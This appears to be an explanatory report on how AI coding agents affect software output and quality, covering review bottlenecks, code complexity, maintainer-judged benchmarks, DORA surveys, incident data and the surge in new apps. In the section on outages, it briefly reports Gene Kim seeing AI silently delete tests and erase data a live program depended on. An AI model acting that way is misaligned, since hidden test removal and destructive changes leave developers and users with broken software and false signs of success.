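y = [α·x^ρ + (1 − α)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here x is the input from the previous stage, such as commits; e is the effort put into the current stage, such as assembling the commits into a pull request; y is the output; and α sets the relative weight of the two inputs. As in Kwa's calculation, σ is the elasticity of substitution. A large increase in code can make up for a shortage of effort if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

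Now suppose AI multiplies x by a factor A while e stays as it was. Dividing the new output by the old one gives the growth factor for this stage:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

The weight θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small change in its input. If θ is 0.75, 1% more commits leads to 0.75% more pull requests. The growth factor from one stage becomes A in the next, so the formula applies to each stage in turn.

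The researchers fitted θ and σ to the results for autocomplete, which helps with typing code and nothing else. The best fit was θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28 at the first step:

G = [0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) = [0.021 + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.55

The formula therefore predicts 55% more files. Feeding 1.55 back in gives 30% more commits, and so on down to releases:

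| Predicted growth | Autocomplete | Agents, if they only wrote code | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code (starting point) | +228% | +741% | no limit |
| Files | +55% | +58% | +59% |
| Commits | +30% | +32% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +20% | +20% |
| Projects | +13% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9.1% | +9.4% | +9.5% |

The three columns are almost identical below the first row because, once a developer has plenty of code, the other inputs are scarce and more code adds almost nothing. With these values, 1 − 1/G³ shrinks by a quarter at each stage. With unlimited code, it starts at 1 and falls to 0.75⁵, or 0.237, after five stages. G is then the cube root of 1/0.763, or about 1.095, so even unlimited free code would raise releases by only 9.5%.

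That ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. With θ still at 0.75, the ceiling would be 31% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 125% at 0.75. At 1, the Cobb-Douglas case that Kwa used for research at Anthropic, there is no ceiling. Demirer and colleagues estimated two numbers from five measurements of one tool as it was in 2022, and they call the model highly stylised. The 228% they started from is also uncertain, because Docker users changed 183% more lines without any AI. If the true effect on code was smaller, a larger share of it reached releases, and the real elasticity is probably higher than 0.25.

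The model also assumes that σ and θ are the same at every stage and holds effort at every later stage fixed. A developer who saves ten hours of typing would presumably spend some of them on reviewing and releasing, which would raise the ceiling. The researchers acknowledge this and say they fixed effort because the full problem has no neat solution.

### Why agents exceed the ceiling

Interactive agents came with a 20% rise in releases, about twice what the formula allows even with unlimited code. Some of the excess may be the enthusiasm that also appears among Docker users. Demirer and colleagues explain it by saying that the ceiling applies to tools that only write code, whereas agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. They found that the effect the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code accounts for only about a third of the agents'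 actual effect on files, commits and pull requests.

If the calculation starts from the measured 65% rise in pull requests instead of from lines of code, the formula predicts 34% more projects and 21% more releases. The actual increases were 26% and 20%. This suggests that the agents of 2025 helped with everything up to opening a pull request but did little for the last two stages.

In the model, the stage at which a tool helps matters more than how much it helps. A tool that directly raised pull requests by 20% would add as many releases as one that raised lines of code by 741%. Autonomous agents fit this idea, since they open pull requests themselves and their effect on pull requests (72%) is about twice their effect on commits (34%). Demirer and colleagues report no effect on releases for these agents because they can't publish a release on their own.

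### Evidence from inside companies

Public projects on GitHub include a lot of hobby work, and many companies never publish their code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) instead studied companies, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineers' work. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a task tracker.

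The firms bought AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some companies than at others. Chen and Stratton compare the change in output at firms that had adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet done so. They assume that output would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups.

Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. These effects are far smaller than those Demirer and colleagues found, for at least two reasons. Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm that adopted agents, including engineers who rarely used them. Their subjects are also mostly full-time professionals, and the effects were small among the most active developers on GitHub too, who made about 12% more commits and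 opened about 9% more pull requests.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues and resolved epics. An issue counts as resolved when its code goes into use, and an epic is a whole project or feature. Neither count rose significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Doing the same work with fewer engineers would also have been a gain, but they found no significant fall in the number of engineers employed. That estimate is imprecise, however, and doesn't rule out a drop of up to 13.8%.

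A revision of 14 November 2026 changed this result. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the revision covers the period to August 2026 and estimates a 13.7% rise in resolved issues, which Chen and Stratton call borderline.

| After firms adopt agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
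| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise; above 12% ruled out | +14%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% until merged | +56% until approved |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The new estimate is higher than the earlier version's limit. Both figures may have been right for their period, because the set of firms changed and the new data cover five more months, in which agents improved and firms gained experience with them. On the November figures, about 38% of the growth in pull requests carries over to finished issues (13.7 ÷ 35.7). The developer study gives a similar ratio for releases, about 31% (20.3 ÷ 65.5). The two studies use different data, methods and measures of finished work, but both suggest that roughly a third of the extra pull requests turn into something finished.

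### Review as the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton blame code review for most of the gap between code written and software released. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's account of the August figures, in which the time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49% and the share of workers who review code rose by 14%. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and Pipeline Mag gives the starting share as 13%.

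Pipeline Mag also reports that pull requests did not get significantly larger. If reviewers were sending back more drafts of the same size, the drafts were probably less finished. But reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said that after AI-generated commits caused outages, their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on that project, and had time to look at the junior engineer's work about once a week, so a second agent would only lengthen the review queue.

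Hiring more reviewers provides limited help. Woodruff reports that in the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. A new employee must first learn how the program works, which may take months, and the people who could teach them are busy reviewing.

Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut the labour spent on coding by 22.7% and raised the labour spent on review by 43.4%. This kind of adjustment, which Demirer and colleagues' model leaves out, may be one reason the number of finished issues has begun to rise. The extra review labour wasn't enough to prevent delays, since pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer and the review itself took nearly 60% longer.

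An O'Reilly article describes the same congestion. It cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, a provider of automated build and test services. Activity was very high on the branches where developers try out changes, but the flow of changes into the main code was flat or falling. The article also quotes Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, who said in June 2026 that verification, review and security slow her team down, while writing code and tests rarely does any more.

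Not everyone has this problem. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani says that how much review a change needs depends on how much damage a fault would do, how long people will keep using the code, and how many people need to understand it. Someone who writes a program for a handful of friends can skip most of the review. That would fit the finding that developers with few earlier releases gained most, although they also differ from professionals in many other ways.

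### Where a larger gain could be hiding

Both studies might have missed a benefit. When the first version of Chen and Stratton's paper came out in January 2026, Jellyfish listed several possible reasons why faster coding had not led to more finished features, including that it was too early. This was at least partly right, since the estimate for resolved issues has since risen from nearly zero to 13.7%.

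Better models seem to matter more than practice with the tools, though the two are hard to separate. Demirer and colleagues found that among people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits held steady for months, then rose sharply after November 2025, when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. People who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change, showed no such rise. Releases may take longer to respond than commits. In the same study they climbed gradually after adoption, but after 30 weeks the effect on releases was still much smaller than the effect on commits.

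Releases may also have become bigger. If commits rise by 109% and releases by 20%, the average release contains roughly 70% more commits, and users may be getting more in each one. Demirer and colleagues do not measure the size of releases, which is a serious gap in their argument. Chen and Stratton did check whether Jira issues had become bigger. They trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the predicted time did not change after firms adopted agents.

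That test would detect a shift to harder tasks but would probably miss engineers doing the same tasks more thoroughly. Jellyfish suggests that some of the time saved goes into extra testing, more careful reviews and tidying up old code, and it found in earlier research that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average. This extra work could benefit users through fewer faults or quicker changes later, but it would not raise the count of finished issues. Jellyfish also thinks that cautious companies give AI low-risk jobs such as old bug reports. This explains the missing gain less well, because fixing a bug usually resolves an issue too.

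Demirer and colleagues' sample leaves out much private code. When they checked it against GitHub's internal records for November 2025, they found that it included only 24.2% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, since the rest worked entirely in private projects. Among the users they had identified, 72.9% of the activity was public, so the sample covers most of what those people did but none of the work of the other three-quarters. Chen and Stratton provide better evidence on private code because their data come from inside companies, and they also find that much of the gain disappears between pull requests and finished work. Their sample is biased too, however, because companies that pay for engineering analytics are presumably better organised than most, as Woodruff notes, and may review more carefully.

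As in the study of Microsoft's engineers, nobody assigned the tools at random. People who expect to benefit tend to adopt first, so the estimates at every stage are probably too high for the average developer. The Docker results suggest that this selection could also contribute to the fall between stages. Docker users changed 183% more lines and released 12% more, so a busy period also seems to affect code much more than releases. Chen and Stratton's smaller numbers are the safer guide to what a company can expect, because the timing of a firm's purchases depends less on any one engineer's plans.

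### AI in the review stage

The strongest reason to expect a change is that AI companies are now building tools for review too. By March 2026, 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data used some form of AI code review. But according to Slashdot's summary, AI took part in only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of the comments, so people were still doing most of the work. AI review therefore has a lot of room to improve, and by the weak-link argument, improving it would matter much more than further gains in writing code.

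Woodruff describes a simulation by Chen and Stratton in which software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding has, output rises 341.4%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but the gap between them gives companies a strong motive to hurry reviewers.

How far AI can take over a step depends on why the step needs a person. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI does not yet do well, while others are procedures that predate AI, such as approvals with a lot of red tape. Demirer suggests smaller teams and more people at the end of the process. Procedures that rely on institutional knowledge are harder to automate. For example, the salon company's reviewer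 may know that one large customer runs an old version of the booking program, and this may not be written down anywhere an agent could read it.

Woodruff worries that companies will only appear to speed up review. They could approve more changes automatically, or set a target time for merging pull requests. Either would shorten the queue, but a manager couldn't tell from the figures whether anyone still understood the changes.

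### Why a release is still an output

Releases and resolved issues are closer to what users receive than lines of code are, but they still measure producers' activity. For each week, Demirer and colleagues count how many of the projects a developer has worked on in the past twelve weeks put out a release. A developer who fixes a typo in a popular program is therefore credited with its releases for twelve weeks. The count can also rise when a developer works on more projects, even if no project releases more often. With agents, developers worked on 26% more projects in a typical week, which could account for much of the 20% rise in releases.

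Producers also decide what to call a release. If the salon company switches from monthly to weekly releases, it will have about four times as many, while the salon owners get the same features a few weeks sooner and have more updates to install. A release that fixes a payment fault counts the same as one that changes the colour of a button. There may also be no demand for the new software. Demirer and colleagues found many more new apps in app stores since 2025 but no rise in total use.

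Resolved issues have the advantage that somebody at the company wanted the work done, though customers may not have wanted it, as with a feature that makes subscriptions harder to cancel.

Some of the loss between pull requests and releases benefits users, because reviewers reject faulty changes. Woodruff interprets the delays in Chen and Stratton's data as review acting as a safeguard under a heavy load, and points out that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. A company that removed this safeguard would ship more releases, but some of the added output would come from changes that a careful reviewer would have stopped.

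## Whether the software that ships works well

AI-assisted code tends to be more complicated than it needs to be, and experienced maintainers would reject much of it. It is much less clear that users encounter more bugs as a result. Surveys and company records point to more failed releases, but Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. AI also finds and fixes bugs in software that people wrote.

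### Code complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

The best evidence on internal quality comes from the open-source projects whose early gain from Cursor had vanished by the third month. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for the settings files that instruct Cursor's agent, and they treated the first appearance of such a file as the date a project adopted Cursor. They kept the 806 projects with at least ten stars (user bookmarks), which removed most toy programs and coursework.

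For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that had no Cursor file, used the same programming languages and had developed similarly over the previous six months. They then predicted how each adopter would have looked without Cursor:

Expected value = the project's usual level + the general level for that month + an adjustment for its age, contributors and similar features

They estimated these terms only from months without Cursor, and counted the difference between the actual and expected values as Cursor's effect. Like Chen and Stratton's comparison of firms, the method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The groups did so before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

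In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month and then disappeared. The effects on quality lasted. He and colleagues scanned the code with SonarQube, which flags likely problems without running the code. Its warnings rose by 30%, and a measure called cognitive complexity rose by 42%, though one passage of the paper gives 25%. Duplicated code did not rise significantly.

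Cognitive complexity estimates how hard code is for a person to follow. It adds a point for each branch or loop, and extra points when one sits inside another. Suppose the salon company's program has three checks, each inside the one before: whether a customer has agreed to text messages, whether the customer has an appointment tomorrow, and whether it is daytime. Those checks score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Written one after another, they score 3, though customers get the same messages either way.

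Warnings and complexity rise as a program grows, and Cursor made programs grow. In a second analysis, He and colleagues found that adopters had no more warnings than other projects of similar size and pace, but their code was 9% more complex. Most of the decline in quality therefore came from writing more code with the usual share of problems, and a smaller part came from code that was more convoluted than necessary.

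The same analysis estimates how much complexity slows a project down the following month:

Change in lines added = (change in complexity)^(−0.718)

By this formula, a project whose complexity doubles adds about 39% fewer lines the next month (2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61). The paper's text gives 64.5%, which doesn't match its coefficient. The 42% rise in complexity that He and colleagues observed would cut lines added by about 22%. Cursor raised lines added by 184% in this analysis, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain. He and colleagues accept that complexity probably can't explain why the gain disappeared. They suspect many developers grew frustrated and stopped using Cursor, and they did find a lasting increase in code among projects that kept revising their Cursor settings.

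"Slower" here means fewer lines added, which is a poor measure of speed, as Kwa's figures on long-winded AI code show. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025, so the 9% and 42% figures come from much weaker tools than today's.

### Nine apps from one prompt

Vibe coding removes the developer who might have simplified the code. In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, da Mota (2026) gave the same prompt three times each to Lovable, v0 and Replit, which build whole web applications from a description. The prompt asked for an app that let nature park visitors record wildlife on a map, report safety problems and sign up for news of particular animals. Nobody corrected the nine resulting apps before SonarQube scanned them.

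| Three apps from each tool, May 2026 | Lovable | v0 | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17,081 | 27,583 | 48,411 |
| Problems flagged | 390 | 254 | 463 |
| Problems per 1,000 lines | 22.8 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Problems classed as bugs | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Places to check for security | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| Estimated repair time | 63 hours | 16 hours | 28 hours |

Replit's apps had almost as few problems per thousand lines as v0's, mainly because they were so long. On average, about 60% of their lines were duplicates, and duplication spreads the same number of problems over more lines. Lovable's apps were the shortest and had the most problems per line. More than half of those problems were calls to outdated functions, which still work but are due to be dropped by their makers. Da Mota suggests that language models tend to use such functions because they were common in the older code the models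 were trained on.

The results also depended on chance. One of Lovable's apps had 59 problems, while the other two had 167 and 164.

This small, preliminary study had no human-written app for comparison, so it can't show that vibe-coded apps are worse than ordinary ones. Nobody checked whether visitors could record a deer, either. SonarQube classed only 14 of the 1,107 problems as bugs, and even those are suspicious code patterns that may never cause a failure.

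### How tangled code reaches users, and when it does not

Duplicated code is an internal fault that can become an external one. If the salon program contains two copies of the code that works out local time, a developer may correct one and overlook the other. Reminders then arrive at a sensible hour, but cancellation notices still go out at three in the morning. da Mota cites research by Trautsch and colleagues in which programs that accumulated more warnings from tools like SonarQube also tended to have more real defects.

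Outdated functions cause problems even later. The nature park's app might work for two years and then break when a web browser stops supporting an outdated function it uses. The park would need someone to repair it, but its staff chose a vibe coding tool because they had no one to write code.

None of this has to happen. A park that uses its app for one summer may never need to change it, and good automated tests would catch the wrong time on a cancellation notice before release. He and colleagues also point out that complexity measures were designed for code written by people, and may penalise patterns that look tangled but are easy for a machine to check. Rewriting a messy program from scratch used to be notoriously expensive and risky, but it is more reasonable if an agent can do it in a day.

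How well software works after release depends partly on whether someone still understands it when it fails. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in early 2026, 52 mostly junior engineers had to use a code library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant finished slightly sooner, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and scored about 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most.

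A quiz taken minutes after a short exercise may not predict much about a team that has run a program for years. Experienced engineers already know most of the code they review, and a developer can ask the assistant to explain it. The trial's results are most worrying for newcomers, who will have to review the code once the current reviewers leave.

### Whether maintainers would accept the changes

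A project's maintainers can judge whether a change suits the project, which scanning tools can't do. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a test of whether a maintainer would merge a given change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They argue that correct code is now the minimum to expect of a model, and that good code is the harder test.

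Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. They listed the requirements for an acceptable solution and marked some as essential. A solution that misses an essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score based on the requirements it meets. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in that release at 45.5%, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.7% for the open-weight Kimi K3. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

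Many of the failures would matter to users. The instructions are deliberately incomplete, like those a busy colleague might give, and the maintainers reward agents that work out what the request implies. A typical task describes a bug in one part of a program but not the same bug in a neighbouring part. In the salon program, an agent told to correct the time zone of reminders should notice that cancellation notices have the same fault.

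An average score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of a model's changes. The model could do moderately well on most tasks, or very well on half and fail the rest. The scores also don't show that agents do worse than people, because Cognition does not give a score for human developers, who might not do especially well. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, partly because checks by people and machines found subtle mistakes in the originals.

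METR (2026) judged AI-written and human-written code by the same standard. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems normally graded by automated tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They would have accepted only 68% of those, so maintainers' verdicts are far from consistent.

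METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR concludes that many AI changes that pass the automated tests would not be merged. The maintainers rejected changes because the main function didn't work, because they broke something else, or because the code was poor. Users would see only some of those faults.

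Projects accept more of the AI-assisted code that developers choose to submit than benchmark results would suggest. A study by Watanabe and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that people made with Claude Code. The developers presumably threw away the worst attempts and corrected others before submitting them, whereas benchmarks score whatever the agent produces. The merged pull requests are therefore closer to what users receive, while the benchmarks show how much work developers still have to do, which vibe coders skip.

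### Failed releases in DORA's surveys

Once a change ships, its faults become visible to users, and DORA has tracked how often releases go wrong since before AI tools were common. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) rests mainly on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It divides delivery into throughput, which covers how quickly and how often changes go live and how fast a team recovers from a bad one, and instability. Instability combines two shares:

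- releases that need urgent repair
- releases that nobody planned and that exist only to fix an incident

DORA's 2025 research compares people with similar traits, workplaces and processes but different levels of AI adoption. Those with higher adoption reported more throughput, better code and better products, but also more instability. In 2024, DORA had estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption went with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability, so only the throughput result has reversed. The 2025 effects were modest. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the change was "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement."

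DORA found no sign that instability does less damage where people use AI more. Failed releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. AI could have reduced the damage if it also sped up repairs, since salon owners would hardly notice if reminders failed for five minutes instead of half a day.

DORA's favourable results need some caution because its measure of adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it, and how much they trust the quality of its output. People who trust AI's output will naturally rate the code it helped write more highly, so part of the link between adoption and code quality could come from the definition. The finding on instability is more convincing because people who think well of AI would not be inclined to exaggerate its failures. But it still comes from comparing people at a single moment, and teams under pressure to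 ship may both use more AI and break more things.

The survey also predates much current practice. In it, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode, where it changes code without direct supervision. Most of the evidence is therefore about chat and autocomplete, and working with agents could lead to more failures or fewer.

DORA's measure of product performance reflects users' experience better than most measures. It covers whether a product helps people accomplish important tasks, keeps their information safe and responds quickly. But DORA surveys the people who build the product, and they may be slow to learn about users' problems, such as not being able to find the settings page.

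Google Cloud (2025), which runs the DORA programme, also reports that AI improves a team's performance more when the team focuses on its users' needs. Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, summarises the finding as also showing that AI adoption harms performance where that focus is missing. A team that doesn't know which feature salon owners need, for example, builds the wrong one sooner. "Performance" here is the respondents' own view of how effective their team is and how well it works together, so the result does not establish that users gained anything.

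DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) treats instability as a stage that companies pass through. It predicts that productivity will follow a J-curve, dipping before it rises, because people need time to learn the tools, they must check code they don't trust (a "verification tax"), and testing and approval take time to catch up. The report advises companies to budget for the dip and keep the tools through it. It does not measure the curve for AI, and it concedes that the depth and length of the dip are unpredictable. A company that has more failures after a year therefore can't tell from this theory whether the decline is temporary. DORA suggests tracking the share of releases that fail, which would at least show whether stability was improving.

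### Bugs and incidents in company records

Companies that sell software for recording engineers' work have data that can show failures people forget or don't mention in surveys. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes a 2025 finding that AI helped individuals finish 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests while their organisations' delivery figures stayed flat. Faros' 2026 figures are far worse, with 54% more bugs per developer, 242.7% more incidents per pull request and 861% more code churn, which usually means code that developers delete or rewrite soon after adding it. Faros says these figures come from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams.

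Faros sells a product that promises companies control over what their coding agents cost and produce. Alarming figures help to sell it, so they need checking against other evidence. The incident figure is also hard to reconcile with the others. If pull requests had nearly doubled and incidents per pull request had more than tripled at the same teams, incidents would have risen almost sevenfold (1.98 × 3.43 ≈ 6.8), which would be very odd beside a 54% rise in bugs. The figures may describe different groups of teams, or companies may have begun to log smaller problems as incidents.

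Bugs per pull request can fall while users are worse off. Suppose the salon company merges 100 pull requests a month and customers report 10 bugs. With agents, it merges 150 and customers report 12. The ratio falls from 10% to 8%, but salon owners run into two more bugs a month. If the developers then split the same work into 300 smaller pull requests, the ratio drops to 4%, but salon owners notice no difference.

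The bug count also gives equal weight to a misspelt button and a reminder sent to the wrong person. It omits how many customers a bug affected and how long it lasted. It may even rise as the software improves, since a company that uses AI to search its old code for faults will record many bugs that had been there for years. Measuring the effect on users would require knowing how often the program failed them, for how long, and what they lost.

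Chen and Stratton's November figures point in a different direction from Faros's. If bug reports had stayed exactly level while pull requests rose by 36%, bugs per pull request would have fallen by about 26% (1 − 1/1.36). Chen and Stratton's estimate is more reliable because they compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. But their records also come from a vendor, and the lack of a significant change in bug reports does not rule out a small increase. Customers may not yet have reported faults in recently released code.

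Users might not meet more bugs partly because reviewers at those firms now spend much longer on each change. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes another response. When the number of changes Spotify merged each month more than doubled, the company reviewed its safeguards and altered its testing, its monitoring of running software and its capacity to undo bad changes. It also changed which work gets priority and automated more of its maintenance. A company that doubled its changes without such measures would probably see more failures with the same AI tools.

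Data in *AI in engineering*, from DX, another vendor, suggest that these worries are common. AI now writes more than half of the code that developers at DX's customers merge. Developers say they save more time every quarter, but DX's researchers are concerned about larger pull requests, developers' confidence in their changes and failure rates.

### Outages and security flaws

Individual accounts of AI-caused failures are easy to find, but most are hard to verify. One came from the junior engineer who told Chen and Stratton about outages after AI-generated commits. Gene Kim, a co-founder of DORA's research, writes in the foreword to its 2025 report that he has seen AI silently delete tests, break features and erase data that a live program depended on. His admission is more credible because he has written a book in favour of vibe coding. He also argues that teams got into trouble because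 their working habits were too slow for the tools. Neither account shows how often such failures happen, or how often people cause the same ones without AI.

The best-documented case is a security flaw, listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-48757, which exposed user data in more than 170 applications that Lovable had generated. Da Mota uses it to illustrate what happens when the tool's customers are not developers. In a software company, a reviewer might have noticed that strangers could read the database. A developer who makes this mistake by hand usually makes it in one program, but here a weakness in the tool spread to every app whose owner didn't know to look for it.

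da Mota also cites an older and much-repeated result by Pearce and colleagues, who found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot completed. They had chosen situations in which security mistakes are likely, and they tested an early version of the tool, so 40% is not an estimate of how much of today's AI-written code is unsafe. Experiments with people are also inconclusive. He and colleagues describe mixed results on whether developers write more or less secure code when they have AI to help them. Even an exact count of flaws in AI-written code would need a comparison with how many people would have introduced in the same amount of work, and with how many AI had removed.

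AI does remove some defects. While preparing its benchmark, Cognition had an agent audit the tasks, and the agent found a security hole in code that one of the open-source projects had already merged. The people who wrote and reviewed the code had missed the hole, which exposed everyone who used the project. After a person confirmed it, Cognition reported it to the project's maintainers.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are components that other programs build on. For some of them, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. A separate program checks each step of every proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. A proof covers every input it applies to, not only the inputs somebody tested. Few projects used to attempt such proofs because they took so much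 work. Experts spent 20 person-years on the proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system.

Many people may benefit from this work without hearing of it, and a count of new apps or features would miss it. It also weakens the idea that cheap code must be poor code, since checking has become cheaper too. But each proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, running one task at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An app built on such a library could still show its users' addresses to strangers if it lacked a rule about who may read them, because that flaw is not a memory error.

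## New apps since 2025 and how many people use them

In the first half of 2026, developers released about twice as many new apps in Apple's App Store as in the same months of 2025, but downloads grew by only 2%. A growing share of new apps attract hardly any users. The extra apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may not have found them yet, and the available data don't show which.

### Mike Judge's missing shovelware

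In 2025, sceptics pointed out that no such surge had happened. Judge (2025), a software developer, writes in his post *Where's the Shovelware?* that he had thought AI made him about 25% faster until he read about METR's 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI made them faster but were actually slower. He timed his own work, but the results were not statistically significant, and he would have needed another four months of records to settle the question.

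Judge therefore looked at public counts of new software. *The shovelware cometh* (Santo, 2026) quotes his central argument that if so many developers were extraordinarily productive, "we should be drowning in choice". Shovelware is cheap software produced in bulk with little care for quality. Judge expected a rush of new websites, phone apps and games, including 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. He found no rush and concluded that the productivity claims didn't match the evidence.

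The argument has an advantage over surveys because it doesn't depend on what developers believe about their own speed. It works best against the boldest claims. If a large share of developers had become ten times faster, some sign of it should have appeared in public. But other changes could easily hide a gain of 20% or 30%. For example, the number of new apps more than halved between 2016 and 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI.

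Judge also assumed that code was the limiting factor. By the weak-link argument, a developer who writes code much faster may still finish only slightly more products, and time saved by a developer at the salon company doesn't add to the number of Steam releases. Five days after Judge's post, Searls (2025) objected in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, just when, in Searls's view, AI coding tools became useful.

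Santo, who had found Judge's question compelling, wrote in February 2026 that the flood of new software had started. Demirer and colleagues found that new public projects and merged pull requests on GitHub grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then rose well above that trend from early 2025. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed more than 5% of all public commits. In *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), Malo, Yu and Qiu use data up to October 2026 and also find a sharp rise in public software creation from early 2025, but mixed results in measures of what people buy and install.

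### How many new apps there are

The most widely quoted counts come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app releases and downloads. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from July, gives the firm's figures for the App Store. New releases peaked at about 890,000 in 2016 and fell to about 420,000 in 2022. They grew by 30% in 2025, to about 600,000, and doubled in the first half of 2026, to about 560,000. The Information reports Sensor Tower's figure for the first quarter of 2026 as 235,800, which implies roughly 324,000 in the second quarter.

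At that pace, there would be more than 1.1 million new apps in 2026, about a quarter more than in 2016. The count for 2025, the first year of coding agents, was still a third below the 2016 peak, which developers reached without AI. A rush of new apps can therefore come from enthusiasm for a market as well as from better tools.

Other counts also show a surge in new apps but differ on its size. The investment firm a16z put growth in new iOS apps at 24% for 2025 and 60% for December alone, according to The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*. Digital Today (2026) reports estimates from Appfigures, a competitor of Sensor Tower.

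| Source of the estimate | Stores | Period | New apps | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower | App Store | 2025 | about 600,000 | +30% |
| a16z, from Sensor Tower and Wells Fargo data | App Store | 2025 | | +24% |
| a16z, from Sensor Tower and Wells Fargo data | App Store | December 2025 | | +60% |
| Sensor Tower | App Store | January–March 2026 | 235,800 | +84% |
| Appfigures | App Store | January–March 2026 | | +80% |
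| Appfigures | App Store and Google Play | January–March 2026 | | +60% |
| Appfigures | App Store | April 2026 | | +89% |
| Appfigures | App Store and Google Play | April 2026 | | +104% |
| Sensor Tower | App Store | January–June 2026 | about 560,000 | about +100% |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the periods and stores covered. Growth was speeding up, so a figure for December is higher than one for the whole of 2025. The 24% and 30% figures, however, cover the same year and store. Both draw on Sensor Tower, which may have revised its estimates between the two.

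Stores constantly remove apps, so counting today's listings by release date can show growth that never happened. If a store gained 100 apps in 2023 and 100 in 2025 but has since removed 40 of the 2023 apps, this method finds 60 and 100, an increase of two-thirds. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by licensing weekly copies of the whole catalogue going back to 2020 and recording when each app first appeared. They found 30,000 to 50,000 new iOS apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Sensor Tower's figures imply a similar number, about 108,000 a month in the second quarter.

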